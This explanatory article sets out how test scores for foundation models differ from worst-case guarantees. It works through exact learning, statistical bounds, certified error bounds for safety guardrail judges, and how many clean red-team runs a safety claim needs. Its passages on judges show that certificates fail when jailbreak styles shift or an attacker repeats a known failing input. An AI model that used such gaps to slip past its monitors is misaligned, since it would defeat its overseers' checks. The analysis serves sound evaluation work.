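# Average-case generalisation and worst-case certification of rule-like behaviour in foundation models

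## What separates being right on average from being right every time?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that people use for many different tasks. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. Developers judge these models mostly by averages. They run a model on hundreds or thousands of test questions and publish the share it answers correctly. That share estimates how often the model will be right on further questions of the same sort. It does not establish that the model follows any particular rule, because a model can score 100% on a long test and still get some similar questions wrong every time. Work on average-case generalisation studies the score, while work on worst-case certification studies the questions that the score can miss.

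### Tasks with a rule behind them

How much this difference matters depends on the task. Nobody has a precise statement of what makes a summary of a news article good, two careful readers may disagree about the same summary, and a slightly worse one is still useful, so it is sensible to report an average rating over many articles. But the rules of arithmetic fix one correct sum for every pair of whole numbers, including pairs that nobody has ever written down.

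A specification is a precise statement of what counts as correct. A capability is rule-like if some rule determines the correct answer, or the forbidden act, for every valid input. Examples include addition and obeying the instruction "never issue a refund above the limit", which a shop might give to a customer-service agent. Under that instruction, the agent can say almost anything, but it must not issue such a refund in any conversation.

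György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *Beyond Statistical Learning*. Where only data define the right answer, as in speech or image recognition, they think it is impossible in general to do well on new inputs regardless of their source. Where the rules are clear, every well-formed input has a definite set of correct responses, and they consider it reasonable to expect a model to get all of them right. Their practical examples include tax law, insurance payouts and shipping costs. They also acknowledge that problems stated in ordinary language are rarely fully specific. The refund rule, for instance, leaves unclear whether a voucher counts as a refund, and someone has to settle such questions before "every valid input" has a definite meaning.

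### Two definitions of error

Any test score depends on which inputs go into the test. An input distribution gives the probability with which each input occurs, in a test or in use. Write $e(x)$ for the probability that the model answers input $x$ wrongly. If the model is deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same answer to the same input, then $e(x)$ is either 0 or 1. The average-case error on a distribution $D$ is the expectation

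$$\mathrm{err}_D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[e(x)],$$

which is the probability of a wrong answer on an input drawn from $D$. The worst-case error is

$$\mathrm{err}^{*} = \sup_{x} e(x),$$

where the supremum runs over all valid inputs. (For a finite set of inputs the supremum is just the largest value.) The frequencies have dropped out of this second formula, so a rare input counts as much as a common one. For a deterministic model $\mathrm{err}^{*}$ is 0 if every answer is right and 1 if a single answer is wrong, with nothing in between. György and colleagues use a slightly more general version of both formulas, and they call the goal of driving the worst-case error to its minimum exact learning.

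Now suppose that a customer demands low average-case error on every possible distribution at once. This may sound like a milder, more statistical request than perfection, but it is the same request. An average never exceeds the largest of the values that go into it, so $\mathrm{err}_D \le \mathrm{err}^{*}$ whatever $D$ is. Conversely, for each input $x$ there is a distribution that puts all its probability on $x$, and the average-case error on that distribution is simply $e(x)$. Together these give

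$$\sup_{D} \mathrm{err}_D = \mathrm{err}^{*}.$$

A deterministic model with an error below 1% on every input distribution makes no errors at all, because if it failed on any input, its error would be 100% on the distribution containing only that input.

Low error on several chosen distributions is a weaker property than being right on every input, because the errors can fall on inputs that are rare in all of those distributions. György and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on logic puzzles in which a few facts and if-then rules determine whether a further statement is true. The model wrote out its reasoning step by step. All the training puzzles came from one generating procedure, and the model's accuracy was 1.0 on new puzzles from that procedure and 0.999 on puzzles from a different one. It generalised impressively, meaning that it performed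 well on inputs not seen in training, but it was not exact. Even a score of 1.0 on both would not have shown that it was, because it could still have failed on puzzles that both procedures rarely generate.

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs in use differ from those in training or testing. The main mathematical theories of generalisation assume that it is absent. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that these theories cover new data that resemble the training data, and that no guarantees are available in general for data that do not. György and colleagues base their case for exact learning on this gap. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know the distribution of future inputs and so has to consider every possible distribution, which by the equation above means every input.

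The last step is a little hasty, since most conceivable distributions will never arise, and a business can tolerate a few mistakes that do little harm. György and colleagues acknowledge the view that steady improvement on benchmarks may remove the errors that matter in practice, but they reply that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable when it could be catastrophic. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much harm one failure would do and who chooses the inputs.

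### A worked case: comparing two numbers

Suppose that a model should report whether one 32-bit number is at least as large as another. A 32-bit number is a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and the specification is to answer "yes" exactly when $a \ge b$. Suppose that the model in fact computes $a > b$, "strictly larger". (György and colleagues use this pair of rules, for numbers of any length, in a proof about what learners can find out from random examples.)

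The two rules disagree only when $a = b$. There are $2^{64}$ possible pairs, about 18 billion billion, and in $2^{32}$ of them, about 4.3 billion, the numbers are equal. If a tester draws both numbers uniformly at random, the average-case error is

$$\frac{2^{32}}{2^{64}} = 2^{-32} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-10}.$$

The worst-case error is 1. A million independent random tests all miss the fault with probability

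$$(1 - 2^{-32})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.9998,$$

or about 99.98%, and in that case the score is a million out of a million. A single test with 7 and 7 exposes the fault at once, provided that somebody thinks of trying it.

The same model looks very different on other distributions:

| How the test pairs arise | Average-case error of the "strictly larger" model |
|---|---|
| Both numbers uniformly at random | $2^{-32}$ |
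| Two numbers that differ by exactly one | 0 |
| A random number, then the same number again half the time and a fresh one otherwise | about 50% |
| Always the same number twice | 100% |

The faulty model answers correctly on every pair that differs by one, even though these pairs look like a demanding test of the boundary between "yes" and "no".

The shift could occur in use when a model handles refund requests. Let $a$ be the limit and $b$ the amount that a customer requests. The faulty model refuses a refund of exactly the limit, which the shop's policy allows. This error almost never occurs on random amounts. But customers who have read that the limit is 100 dollars will quite often ask for 100 dollars, and the figure of $2^{-32}$ doesn't measure how often they do.

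Passing the test with 7 and 7 would rule out one wrong rule, but the model could still have another fault that affects some other pair. György and colleagues note that checking a neural network on this task by testing alone might mean running it on every input. For pairs of 32-bit numbers, that would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second.

### Variation from run to run

The comparison model always gives the same answer to the same pair. Language models usually sample their text randomly, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. This variation between runs is separate from variation across inputs or distributions, and a single average can hide which kind is present.

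Two models can have the same average-case error of 1% but fail in different ways. A patchy model is wrong on every run for 1% of the inputs and right on every run for the rest, so its worst-case error is 100%. A noisy model is wrong on 1% of runs for every input, so its worst-case error is 1%. If a tester picks one question at random and asks it a hundred times, the noisy model gives at least one wrong answer with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%. For the patchy model that probability is only 1%, because the tester has most likely picked a question it always gets right. If the input distribution changes, the noisy model's average error stays at 1%, but the patchy model's can end up anywhere between 0 and 100%. Removing randomness does not fix patchiness, since the comparison model is deterministic and still gets 7 and 7 wrong every time.

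### Two meanings of "certificate"

Researchers use the word "certificate" for both average-case and worst-case guarantees, which can be confusing. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies "judges", models that classify another model's outputs as safe or unsafe. The certificate is an upper bound on the judge's expected error, and it holds with 95% confidence for prompts and responses from one fixed source. For the source to be fixed, the monitored model's weights, its system prompt, its method of generating text and the distribution of user prompts must all stay the same. If a change in deployment alters the distribution, the bound needs recomputing. A proved bound of this type is a distribution-level certificate.

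In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) worry that high average accuracy can mask incorrect behaviour, and they use "certification" to mean a much stronger guarantee. They fix a hypothesis class, the set of input-output functions that the model could compute. A certificate is a set of inputs with their correct answers such that any function in the class that gets those right also gets every other input right. If the class held only the two comparison rules, the pair (7, 7) with the answer "yes" would be a complete certificate, but it may not be enough for a larger class. Exact certification means establishing correctness on every input in a stated domain, whether through such examples or through a mathematical proof about the model.

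The faulty comparison model has an error rate below one in a billion on uniformly random pairs, and enough random tests could establish this at any confidence short of certainty. The model still gets 4.3 billion pairs wrong, so no valid exact certificate for it can exist.

### Where the two goals come from

Both goals predate foundation models by decades. In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theory of how a learner might identify a language, defined as a set of strings, from a stream of examples. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) explains the theory with a guessing game. A teacher has a set of numbers in mind and reveals its members one at a time. After seeing 6, 18 and 60, the learner guesses "the multiples of six". The teacher then reveals 14, and the learner changes the guess to "the even numbers". The learner succeeds if, from some point on, the guess is exactly right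 and never changes again. Nobody tells the learner when it has reached that point, so in Gold's model a learner can be exactly right without ever being able to know it. Gold also proved that no learner can succeed from positive examples alone (examples of what belongs to the language) on a collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one.

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) allows some error but requires learning to be fast. Given examples drawn from an arbitrary distribution, the learner must, with high probability and in a feasible number of steps, produce a program that almost always outputs "yes" when it should, as measured under the same distribution. This is the origin of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In the original definition, the program must never output "yes" wrongly on any input, though Valiant also allowed for a version with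 errors of both kinds.

Valiant's definition requires the learner to find a program that does well on any given distribution, but the program may differ from one distribution to another. Exactness is a stricter requirement because a single program must do well on all distributions.

In 1987 Dana Angluin returned to the goal of exact learning with an algorithm called L\*, which relies on a more helpful teacher. Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* describes how L\* infers an unknown regular language (one that a simple finite-state machine can recognise) by asking two kinds of question, and notes its many uses since then in the design and verification of systems. A membership query asks whether a given item belongs to the target set. An equivalence query proposes a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample. Angluin's *Queries and Concept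 Learning* (1988) set out the wider theory and compared Valiant's criterion with the exact one, under which the learner gets a single final guess, "and that guess must be exactly right".

Learning to be right every time can be far harder than learning to be right on average. If the target is one unknown string of $n$ bits, like a password, a learner with only equivalence queries may need $2^n - 1$ of them to find it, but a number of random examples proportional to $n$ is enough to be right on average.

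Angluin also recognised that a human expert may be unable to answer an equivalence query reliably, and suggested drawing random examples instead and accepting the hypothesis if it fits them all. With this change, the method reaches only the approximate goal. In the comparison task, a teacher who can answer equivalence queries rejects the hypothesis "strictly larger" by giving a counterexample such as (7, 7). A million random pairs contain no counterexample 99.98% of the time, in which case the learner accepts the wrong rule.

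## What does a statistical guarantee promise?

Random tests that miss the comparison model's fault are still good evidence that the model rarely errs on random pairs. A statistical guarantee quantifies this evidence by giving an upper bound on average-case error and a level of confidence in that bound. The bound holds only if the tester sampled the test inputs correctly and the inputs in use come from the same distribution.

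### Testing a finished model

Suppose that a tester takes a finished model and draws $n$ inputs from a distribution $D$. The draws are independent, which means that earlier draws have no influence on later ones. Each test then has the same probability $\mathrm{err}_D$ of producing a wrong answer, and the observed error rate $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}$ is an average of $n$ independent results. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far such an average is likely to stray:

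$$\Pr\left(\,|\widehat{\mathrm{err}} - \mathrm{err}_D| \ge t\,\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $t$:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 tests, this gives a margin of 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model gets 300 of the 10,000 wrong, its average-case error lies between about 1.6% and 4.4%. A tester who only needs an upper limit can replace $\ln 40$ with $\ln 20$, which reduces the margin to 1.2 points.

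The formula doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of possible inputs, so 10,000 tests are as informative about $2^{64}$ pairs as about a few thousand. A smaller margin takes many more tests, about 1.8 million for a margin of 0.1 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality is also loose for models that seldom fail, and sharper bounds exist for a test with no observed failures.

The 95% refers to the random draw of test inputs. If many testers each drew their own 10,000 inputs, at least 95% of them would get an interval that contains the true error, but none of them could tell whether their own interval does.

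Real benchmarks often break the independence condition. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe writing a test item as drawing a question and then drawing a phrasing for it. Curators usually write one phrasing per question, and the same people or software write all of them, so the items share a style. Language models are sensitive to phrasing, so a shared style can push many results in the same direction. In an extreme case, 10,000 questions might consist of 100 independently drawn templates with 100 variants each, and the model might pass or fail all the variants of a template together. The tester then has only 100 independent results, and the margin is 13.6 points instead of 1.4.

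### Choosing a model with the same data

Hoeffding's bound also requires that the test data played no part in the choice of model. If a thousand models each answer 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, each has an average-case error of 50%, but with probability 99.7% the best of them gets at least 16 questions right. A developer who picks that model and reports 80% accuracy is reporting a result of the selection, because the model's expected accuracy on new questions is still 50%. Training is the same kind of selection, made among vastly more candidates.

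The usual remedy is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so with a thousand candidates, the developer allows each one's interval a 0.005% chance of failing instead of 5%. The developer can then have 95% confidence that all thousand intervals hold, including the one for the candidate they pick. With 10,000 tests, the margin grows from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

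Equal shares don't work for neural networks, which have far too many possible settings. PAC-Bayes bounds, which combine Valiant's framework with a Bayesian-style prior, use unequal shares. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a code in which every candidate $h$ has a description of $|h|$ bits, and no description is the beginning of another. A candidate then gets the share $2^{-|h|}$ of the permitted failure probability $\beta$. These shares add up to at most 1, by a result called Kraft's inequality, so the union bound applies and gives, with confidence $1-\beta$ and for all candidates at once,

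$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

The new term $|h| \ln 2$ is the complexity term. A model that memorises its training data needs a long description and pays for it, while a model with a short description has had little room to memorise. The bound holds for any training method. (In more general versions, the developer picks a model at random from a learned distribution, and the divergence of that distribution from the prior replaces $|h|\ln 2$.)

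Whether the result is useful depends on the ratio of bits to examples. By this formula, an 80-bit description adds about 19 percentage points to the error bound with 792 examples, and about 1 point with 300,567. A million-bit description adds more than 100 points even with the larger sample, which makes the bound vacuous, meaning that it would hold even if every answer were wrong. Describing a full language model takes billions of bits, so researchers treat the original model as given and describe only the change made by further training. This is legitimate as long as the original model did not learn from the certification data.

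### Certified bounds for safety judges

Lamb and colleagues used this method to certify language-model judges. They started from five existing judges, known as guardrail models: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They trained each on four safety benchmarks, using several kinds of adaptor (a small set of parameters added to a frozen model). After training, they rounded the adaptor's parameters to a few bits each, compressed the result and counted the bits. They used the same examples for training and for the certificate, and separate examples to measure test error.

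Their most compact adaptor, LoRA-GT, has one to four trainable numbers per layer and rounds them all using a single scale. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, its smallest version takes 80 bits, compared with 576 if each layer has its own scale. The more familiar LoRA adaptor takes between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest benchmark. The ranges below cover the five models, and the bounds hold with 95% confidence.

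| Benchmark | Training and certification examples | LoRA-GT: certified error bound | LoRA-GT: measured test error | LoRA: measured test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

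On BeaverTails, the certified bound is within two percentage points of the measured error for every model. On Egida, the bound is at least about twice the measured error. However, the Egida test set has only 196 examples, so the measured error could be off by nearly 10 points.

The LoRA judges were more accurate on every benchmark, but their certificates were all vacuous, so a tighter certificate does not indicate a better judge. The comparison slightly favours LoRA, because Lamb and colleagues chose its reported settings by test error. A developer with data to spare can also hold some out of training and use it to compute a bound on the finished model. Holding out about 10% of the data gave tighter bounds than PAC-Bayes on the two smallest benchmarks, and 1% was enough on Aegis. The advantage of PAC-Bayes is that it can use the same examples for training and certification, which helps when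 examples are scarce.

When a change to the monitored model, its settings or its users' prompts voids the certificate, renewing it for an unchanged judge takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. A certificate can cover jailbreak attempts, which try to trick a model into unsafe answers, and the Egida dataset consists entirely of them. But the certificate covers those attempts only at the frequencies in the dataset, and a new style of attack changes the distribution. Egida's responses come from a mixture of ten models, and Lamb and colleagues note that the certificate for the mixture does not transfer to any single model in it.

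Similar bounds now exist for models that solve problems. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) worked with a 4-billion-parameter model and tasks whose answers a program can check, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a version with many adjustable parameters, then trained a highly compressible one to imitate it. The compressed model's guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below its measured accuracy and 9–51% above the original model's measured accuracy.

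Their theorem separates the uncertainty due to the choice of questions from the uncertainty due to randomness in the model's answers. Sampling 64 answers per question made the second negligible, but only more questions can reduce the first. If the distribution changes, the bound no longer applies. A new bound can be computed using labelled examples from the new distribution. If those examples had no influence on the choice of model, this bound needs only a Hoeffding-type margin and no complexity term.

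Larger models don't necessarily have worse bounds. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by a record of its training instead of a list of its parameters. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a stronger teacher picks among them. The record contains only the picks, and anyone with the same random seed can use it to rebuild the student. Its length depends on how much the teacher and student disagree, not on the number of parameters. For language models with billions of parameters, the resulting bounds tighten as model and dataset grow together. Better compression brings the bound closer to the true average error, but that average is still over the original distribution.

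### When the inputs change

The best-known theory of distribution shift tries to bound the error on a new distribution without any labelled examples from it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a source distribution $S$, where the developer has correct answers, and a target distribution $T$, where the model will work. For every yes-or-no classifier $h$ in a hypothesis class $H$,

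$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The first term is the error on the source. The second measures how differently the two distributions treat disagreements within the class:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \left|\Pr_{S}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{T}[h(x) \ne h'(x)]\right|.$$

The divergence is large if some pair of functions almost always agrees on source inputs but often disagrees on target inputs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single function in the class achieves.

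To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the function that achieves $\lambda$. On a target input, the model can be wrong only if $h^*$ is wrong or the model disagrees with $h^*$. Moving from source to target raises the disagreement rate by at most half the divergence. On the source, the disagreement rate is at most the model's error plus that of $h^*$. Combining these facts gives the bound.

A simpler measure of distance would compare the probabilities of every possible set of inputs, but Ben-David and colleagues note that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Their own divergence compares only sets on which at least two functions in the class disagree, and a developer can estimate it from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The estimate adds a term that grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how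 many different labellings the class can produce. Zhu and colleagues observe that measures like the VC dimension grow with the number of parameters and often give uninformative bounds for modern language models.

The term $\lambda$ matters even if the inputs look identical. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that a divergence of zero between the two input distributions may not be enough. For example, if two companies apply opposite refund policies to the same requests, no single model suits both. For a rule-like capability, the correct answer does not depend on where the input came from, so $\lambda$ is zero whenever the model class contains the correct rule.

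Suppose that in the comparison task the class contains only the two rules $a \ge b$ and $a > b$. Both numbers are uniformly random on the source, while on the target the second number copies the first in half of the pairs. The two rules disagree only on equal pairs, which have probability $2^{-32}$ on the source and about 50% on the target, so half the divergence is about 50%. The faulty model has practically zero source error, so the bound on its target error is about 50%, which matches its actual error. But the bound for the correct model is also about 50%, because the divergence depends on the class, not on which rule in it the model follows.

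### Limiting the shift

A simpler bound needs no hypothesis class. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of input $x$ in testing and $q(x)$ for its probability in use, and suppose that no input is more than $K$ times as likely in use as in testing, so that $q(x) \le K p(x)$ for every $x$. If the correct answers stay the same, then

$$\mathrm{err}_q = \sum_x q(x)\,e(x) \le K \sum_x p(x)\,e(x) = K\,\mathrm{err}_p.$$

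The error grows at most $K$-fold. For a model with an error of 0.01% in testing, the bound develops as follows:

| Largest increase in any input's frequency ($K$) | Bound on error in use |
|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

The bound in the last row is uninformative because it holds for any model. The bounds above it cannot be improved without further information, because the inputs that become $K$ times as frequent may be exactly the ones the model gets wrong.

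The uncertainty of the test is also multiplied by $K$. Hoeffding's upper margin of 1.2 points after 10,000 tests becomes more than 100 points at $K = 100$. If each of the ten models behind Egida supplied a tenth of the responses, $K$ would be 10 for any one of them, and a certified error of 36% for the mixture would give no useful bound on that model's own error.

Distributionally robust optimisation is a family of training methods built on the same idea. These methods minimise the largest average error over a set of distributions, such as all $q$ with $q(x) \le K p(x)$, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error on one distribution.

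That largest error has a concrete meaning. Imagine an opponent who wants to make the model look as bad as the limit $K$ allows. The opponent makes the inputs with the highest error $K$ times as frequent, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1. The chosen inputs made up a fraction $1/K$ of the test distribution, so the result is the average error on the worst $1/K$ of inputs. With $K = 100$, it is the average error on the worst 1%. For a deterministic model this equals

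$$\min(1,\; K\,\mathrm{err}_p).$$

The patchy and noisy models both have an average error of 1%, but on the worst 1% of inputs the patchy model's error is 100% and the noisy model's is still 1%. Telling them apart takes many runs on many inputs, and the worst $1/K$ of inputs is a small sample. With 10,000 test inputs and $K = 1{,}000$, it contains only ten.

As $K$ grows, the set of permitted distributions expands until it includes those that put all their probability on a single input, and the largest average error then equals the worst-case error $\mathrm{err}^*$. For the faulty comparison model and uniformly random pairs, the largest average error reaches $\mathrm{err}^*$ at $K = 2^{32}$, where the opponent can use only equal pairs. If the test procedure never generates some valid input, no finite $K$ covers a user who sends it.

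$K$ is an assumption about future users and cannot be determined from test results. It may be reasonable for a stable population of customers who have no reason to seek out mistakes. But an attacker who has found one failing input can send it every time, and then the relevant $K$ is one divided by that input's frequency in testing. Some results relax the limit on every input. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a bound that uses the Rényi divergence, a summary of the ratios $q(x)/p(x)$. This bound applies when the relation between inputs and answers is the same in both domains and the learner has reweighted its training examples to resemble the target. The divergence can tolerate a few extreme ratios, but using it still requires some knowledge of the target distribution.

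### Sets of answers that usually contain the right one

Conformal prediction expresses a model's uncertainty as a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. Suppose a developer wants a rate of at least 90% and has 999 calibration inputs with known answers. For each input, the developer computes a score for how badly the correct answer fits the model's prediction, such as one minus the probability the model assigns to that answer. The 900th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new input, the set includes every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

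If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score is therefore among the lowest 900 with probability at least 90%. This holds for any model, though a poor model will produce large sets.

The 90%, called the coverage, is an average over inputs and possible calibration samples. Suppose nine in ten refund requests are routine, and their sets always include the correct decision. The remaining tenth are for exactly the limit, and their sets never include the correct decision. The coverage is still 90%, as guaranteed. A developer who identifies this group in advance can calibrate it separately to get 90% coverage within the group, but that figure is again an average over the group's members.

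Raising the coverage target doesn't guarantee that the model answers correctly. With 999 calibration inputs, any target above 99.9% forces the method to include every possible answer. On the comparison task, the set then always contains both "yes" and "no", so it always includes the right answer but is useless. Lamb and colleagues note that guarantees from held-out data, including those from conformal prediction, depend only on the held-out results and their number. Two models with the same held-out scores therefore get the same guarantee, whichever rule each one computes. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, gives a guarantee for that specific input, but the guarantee covers only small changes to the input.

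### Testing on many benchmarks

Developers usually respond to distribution shift by testing on more distributions, which strengthens the guarantee. Suppose they test a finished model on 50 benchmarks, each with 10,000 independent questions. The union bound then gives 95% confidence that all 50 measured error rates are at once within about 2 percentage points of the true rates.

The results also cover every mixture of the 50 distributions. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the separate errors, so it cannot exceed the largest one. This guarantee is useful to a developer who knows that future inputs will resemble some mixture of the benchmarks but doesn't know the proportions. The $K$-fold bound extends this guarantee to distributions in which no input is more than $K$ times as likely as in some mixture.

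A new benchmark may lie outside all of these. For the comparison model, a benchmark with many equal pairs lies far outside every mixture of random pairs and pairs that differ by one. If we treat the 50 benchmarks as a sample from a population of possible benchmarks, the sample size is only 50, and Hoeffding's margin for the average error on a further benchmark is about 19 points. Even this margin requires the benchmarks to have been drawn at random, and researchers choose them because they are interesting, convenient or currently difficult.

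György and colleagues say that when a model does badly on a new benchmark, developers add training data to fill the gap, retrain and test again. The benchmark has then influenced the choice of model, so the bound for a finished model applies to the retrained one only if it is tested on fresh questions. The added data may also fix the problem only for cases like those in the benchmark, and the next benchmark can then expose a similar fault.

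## How many tests does it take to show that failures are rare?

If a model passes all of 10,000 random tests, Hoeffding's inequality still allows an error rate of up to 1.2%. This is far too pessimistic, because a model that failed 1.2% of the time would pass them all with probability below $10^{-50}$. Passing every test supports a much lower limit on the error rate, though establishing a very low limit this way takes a great many tests.

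### The rule of three

Suppose that each test fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the tester rules out every value of $p$ that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The remaining values satisfy

$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

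By the rule of three, if all $n$ tests are clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean tests the limit is 0.03%, about one-fortieth of the limit from Hoeffding's inequality. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in a million takes about three million clean tests, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence. If one test fails, the 95% limit rises to about $4.7/n$.

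To have a good chance of passing, a model needs a true failure rate far below the claimed one. If its true rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million tests without failing. For a 95% chance, its true rate has to be about one in 58 million.

After a repair, the developer has to start counting again with fresh tests. Choosing among many versions also weakens the evidence. If 20 versions each fail on one in a million inputs, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all three million of its fresh tests.

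### What the tests have to be like

The rule assumes that the grader marks every answer correctly. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the limit becomes $3/(0.8n)$, and showing that the failure rate is at most one in a million takes 3.75 million tests. If the grader always overlooks one kind of failure, such as refunds paid as vouchers, no number of tests can show that it is rare.

Independence is harder to arrange. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction for prompts that come in families. With $m$ prompts per family and a correlation of $\rho$ between results within a family, the effective number of tests is roughly

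$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce the effective number to 29% of the nominal one.

The tester also has to decide what counts as one test. Kaur discusses a result in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted each prompt as one test. The published figures give a failure rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%, but they aren't enough to calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users encounter. Similarly, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one test.

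Finally, the test inputs have to come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. If some inputs are up to $K$ times as frequent in use as in testing, the limit becomes $3K/n$, so with $K = 100$, three million tests without a failure show only that the failure rate in use is below one in 10,000. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. However, the queries were ordinary ones, and the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers send. The mismatch can be greater for software agents. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) points out that many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. An agent at work receives a stream of emails, chats and files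 and acts through tools, so its behaviour may differ from its test answers.

### How small rates compound

A failure rate that sounds low for one step can be high for a long task. If a task has $n$ steps, each step fails independently with probability $p$, and any failure ruins the task, then the task succeeds with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 99.9% reliability per step, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability $0.999^{1000}$, about 37%. For 99% success over 1,000 steps, the failure rate per step has to be

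$$p = 1 - 0.99^{1/1000} \approx 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. Showing this by testing single steps takes about 300,000 clean tests. A tester can instead run the whole task, and 299 clean runs then establish 99% success. The number of steps is almost the same, but the whole-task test doesn't assume that steps fail independently of each other. (The measure pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly on all of $k$ runs, captures compounding over repeated runs.)

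Without independence, the average failure rate per step is a much weaker guide to how often the task fails. With an average rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps, the share of tasks that fail could be as low as 0.1%, if one misreading at the start ruins every step, or as high as 100%, if each task contains exactly one error. However the errors are related, the union bound limits the probability of task failure to at most $np$, where $n$ is the number of steps and $p$ is the average failure rate per step. At one failure in 100,000 steps, a 1,000-step task therefore succeeds at least 99% of the time.

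Error correction can make long tasks much more reliable. If a process is 99.9% reliable per step and a checker catches and repairs 99% of its errors, the error rate falls to one in 100,000 per step, and success over 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 99%. Majority voting among three independent attempts at each step raises success to 99.7%, because two attempts have to fail on the same step, which happens about three times in a million. But voting relies on errors being independent, so it helps the noisy model described earlier but not the patchy one, which fails on the same inputs every time.

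### What a clean benchmark run shows

Kaur's paper, from July 2026, asks which claims a run without failures supports. It compares two hypotheses about a category of harm: an elevated rate $p$, and an acceptable rate of half that. After $n$ clean tests, the odds of the elevated rate against the acceptable one change by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

For 520 tests and an elevated rate of 0.1%, the factor is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would now put the probability of the elevated rate at 44%. Kaur's table gives the number of clean tests needed for several claims:

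| Claim | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 0.01% | $p$ = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below a stated limit (95% confidence) | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with harm rate $p$ would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
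| The odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The limit in the first row is the rule of three, so a small test supports only a high limit.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the worrying failure rate is 1%, a run with no harmful outputs is strong evidence against it. Only 0.5% of models with that rate would pass, so a pass shifts the odds against it by more than a factor of ten. But 59% of models with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass, as would 95% of those with a rate of 0.01%. When a model passes, Kaur advises claiming only an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one in 174, instead of reporting that no harmful outputs occurred.

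The size of the shift needed depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs the factor of 100 in the last row.

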